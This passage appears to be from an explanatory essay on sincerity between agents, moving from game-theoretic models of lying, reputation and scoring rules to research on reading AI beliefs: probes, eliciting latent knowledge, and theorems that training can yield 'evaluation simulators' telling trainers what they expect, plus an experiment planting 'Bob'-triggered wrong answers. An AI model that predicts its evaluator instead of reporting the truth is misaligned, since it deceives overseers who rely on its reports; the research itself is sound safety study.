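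Commitments also don't prevent half-truths. The manager who tells her employee that the board will discuss promotions at its next meeting keeps all three commitments, because her statement is true, she believes it, and she has every reason to know it.

Probabilities are difficult to enforce too. If Ana tells Ben that his talk had a 0.3 probability of being good, and a panel of experts later judges it good, she hasn't broken any commitment. Only a long record can count against her. If she gives 0.3 to a hundred talks and 60 of them turn out to be good, her figures were too low, but the record can't show whether she believed them.

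### When self-interested agents are sincere anyway

Nobody needs to enforce sincerity if agents gain nothing by lying. In 1993 Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Edmund Durfee described agents that choose messages the way they choose any other action, by estimating how much each option would benefit them. To make that estimate, the sender predicts how the receiver will react. The receiver considers what the sender stands to gain before deciding whether to believe the message. Neither agent assumes that messages are truthful, but telling the truth is often the best choice.

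When a speaker and a listener share interests, the speaker has a reason to be honest and the listener has a reason to believe the message. For example, one of two robots in a warehouse might discover that the left-hand corridor is blocked. If they are carrying parts of the same machine, the first robot gains by telling the second. The second can work this out, so it believes the message. If they are racing for the only free charging point, the first robot would like to send its rival down the blocked corridor. The second can work that out too, so it ignores whatever it hears.

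Where interests differ, a speaker may still be honest to protect her reputation. Suppose Ana would gain 5 points today by lying to Ben. Each later conversation in which Ben believes her is worth 2 points to her, and after every conversation there is a 0.8 probability of another. She can expect 0.8/0.2, or 4, more conversations, so his trust is worth 8 points to her. If he is certain to find out about the lie before they next speak, and would never believe her again, she does better to be honest. If he has only a 0.5 probability of finding out, she loses 4 points on average from the lie, which is less than the 5 she gains. Reputation therefore has the same weakness as commitments, since a speaker is punished only for the lies that other people discover.

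Lying may also be costly in itself, because of guilt, the effort of making things up or the risk of a fine. Navin Kartik analyses this possibility in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, and a simplified version shows how it works. Ana rates Ben's talk out of 100. She would like him to think that it was b points better than she believes it was. If she adds x points to her honest rating, and Ben, who expects her to exaggerate, takes off e points, her total loss is:

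(x − e − b)² + kx²

The first part is how far Ben's opinion ends up from the one she wants him to have. The second is the cost of exaggerating, and k measures how much she minds it. Her loss is lowest when x = (b + e)/(1 + k). If Ben has judged her correctly, e equals x, which gives:

x = b/k

With b = 10 and k = 2, Ana adds 5 points to every rating and Ben takes them off again, so her ratings are all insincere but never fool him. She can't stop exaggerating, because he would still deduct 5 points from an honest rating and underrate his own talk. Her loss is 100 + 50 = 150. A sincerity rule that Ben knew she couldn't break would reduce her loss to 100 and leave him with the same opinion.

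The exaggeration shrinks as k grows. This pattern stops near the top of the scale, since Ana can't give more than 100 points. Kartik finds that senders there cluster on the highest messages, so Ben could no longer tell a very good talk from an excellent one.

It is also possible to reward sincere reports directly. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting her actual probability. One such rule charges Ana the squared difference between her figure, r, and the outcome, which is 1 if the talk was good and 0 if it was bad. If she really believes 0.3, she expects to pay:

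0.3(1 − r)² + 0.7r²

Ana's expected penalty is lowest at r = 0.3, where it is 0.21. If she reported 0.9, it would be 0.57. The rule works only if somebody eventually finds out how good the talk was and Ana has nothing bigger to gain from influencing Ben's opinion. If his company at the conference is worth more to her than the extra penalty of 0.36, she will still report 0.9.

### Trying to read beliefs directly

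All these incentives apply to what an agent says. Some AI researchers have instead tried to find out what a system believes by looking inside it. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues searched the internal activity of language models for a pattern that behaves as a belief should. They gave a model each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and looked for a score that assigned the two versions probabilities adding up to 1 and clearly favoured one of them. The search did not use the correct answers. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

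Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann replied in 2023 that adding "not" to a statement tends to reverse whether most people would accept it, as well as its truth. A probe (a small program that reads a model's internal activity) might therefore pick up on popular opinion instead of the model's own. They also found that such probes could fail after very simple changes to the statements.

Another approach is to train a system to report its beliefs. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this problem "eliciting latent knowledge". They were mainly concerned with things the system knows but its developers can't observe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and prove limits on what training can guarantee.

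They count an answer y to a question about Y as honest if, for every other possible answer ŷ:

P(Y = y given what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = ŷ given what the agent observes)

The probabilities are the agent's own, so an honest agent gives its best guess. This differs slightly from the sincerity rule, since an agent that assigns 0.4 to sunshine, 0.3 to rain and 0.3 to fog must answer "sunshine" even though it thinks that answer is probably wrong.

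An honest answer can still be false, but Friedl and colleagues show that for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, the honest answers are exactly the true ones. Developers could therefore hope to make agents honest by rewarding true answers.

Trainers can reward only what they judge to be true. Suppose an engineer trains a system to tell working code from faulty code, and she judges all 1,000 training examples correctly. A system that reports whether the code works would get full marks, but so would one that predicts what the engineer would say, so the training doesn't favour either. If a program then has a fault too subtle for her to notice, the first system will call it faulty and the second will call it correct.

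Friedl and colleagues call the second system an "evaluation simulator" and prove two theorems about it. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable system will be an evaluation simulator, because simulating the evaluator earns the highest reward. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

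The second theorem covers any training method that doesn't favour one system over another when both do equally well in training. It shows that such a method can't exclude the bad outcome, but it doesn't give the probability of that outcome. The theorem wouldn't apply to a method that favoured honest systems, perhaps by using information about their internal workings, and Friedl and colleagues suggest that researchers look for such a method.

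The other assumptions mostly make the developers' task easier. The system and the developers describe the world with the same variables, every question has a clear meaning, and the system is never wrong about what it observes. Dropping these assumptions would probably make the problem harder, since a system with very different concepts might have no belief that corresponds to the question. The theorem about predictable mistakes also assumes that the system makes a single decision, that the best decision depends on the circumstances, and that the decision affects nothing except the reward.

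Scoring rules don't overcome these results. Friedl and colleagues point out that a scoring rule takes a forecaster's goals as given and rewards each report once the outcome is known. Developers want a system to keep answering honestly after training, when nobody rewards its answers and nobody may ever learn the outcome.

Experiments suggest that the bad outcome isn't inevitable, at least for methods that examine a model's internal activity. Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to give systematically wrong answers when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained a probe on the models' internal activity, using only prompts without the name, and tested it on prompts with the name. Even on questions harder than those used to train the probe, it recovered about three quarters of the accuracy that the wrong answers had lost. However, the researchers had planted the errors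 themselves, so they knew in advance what the probe should find. They wouldn't know this for a system that had learned to mislead people on its own.
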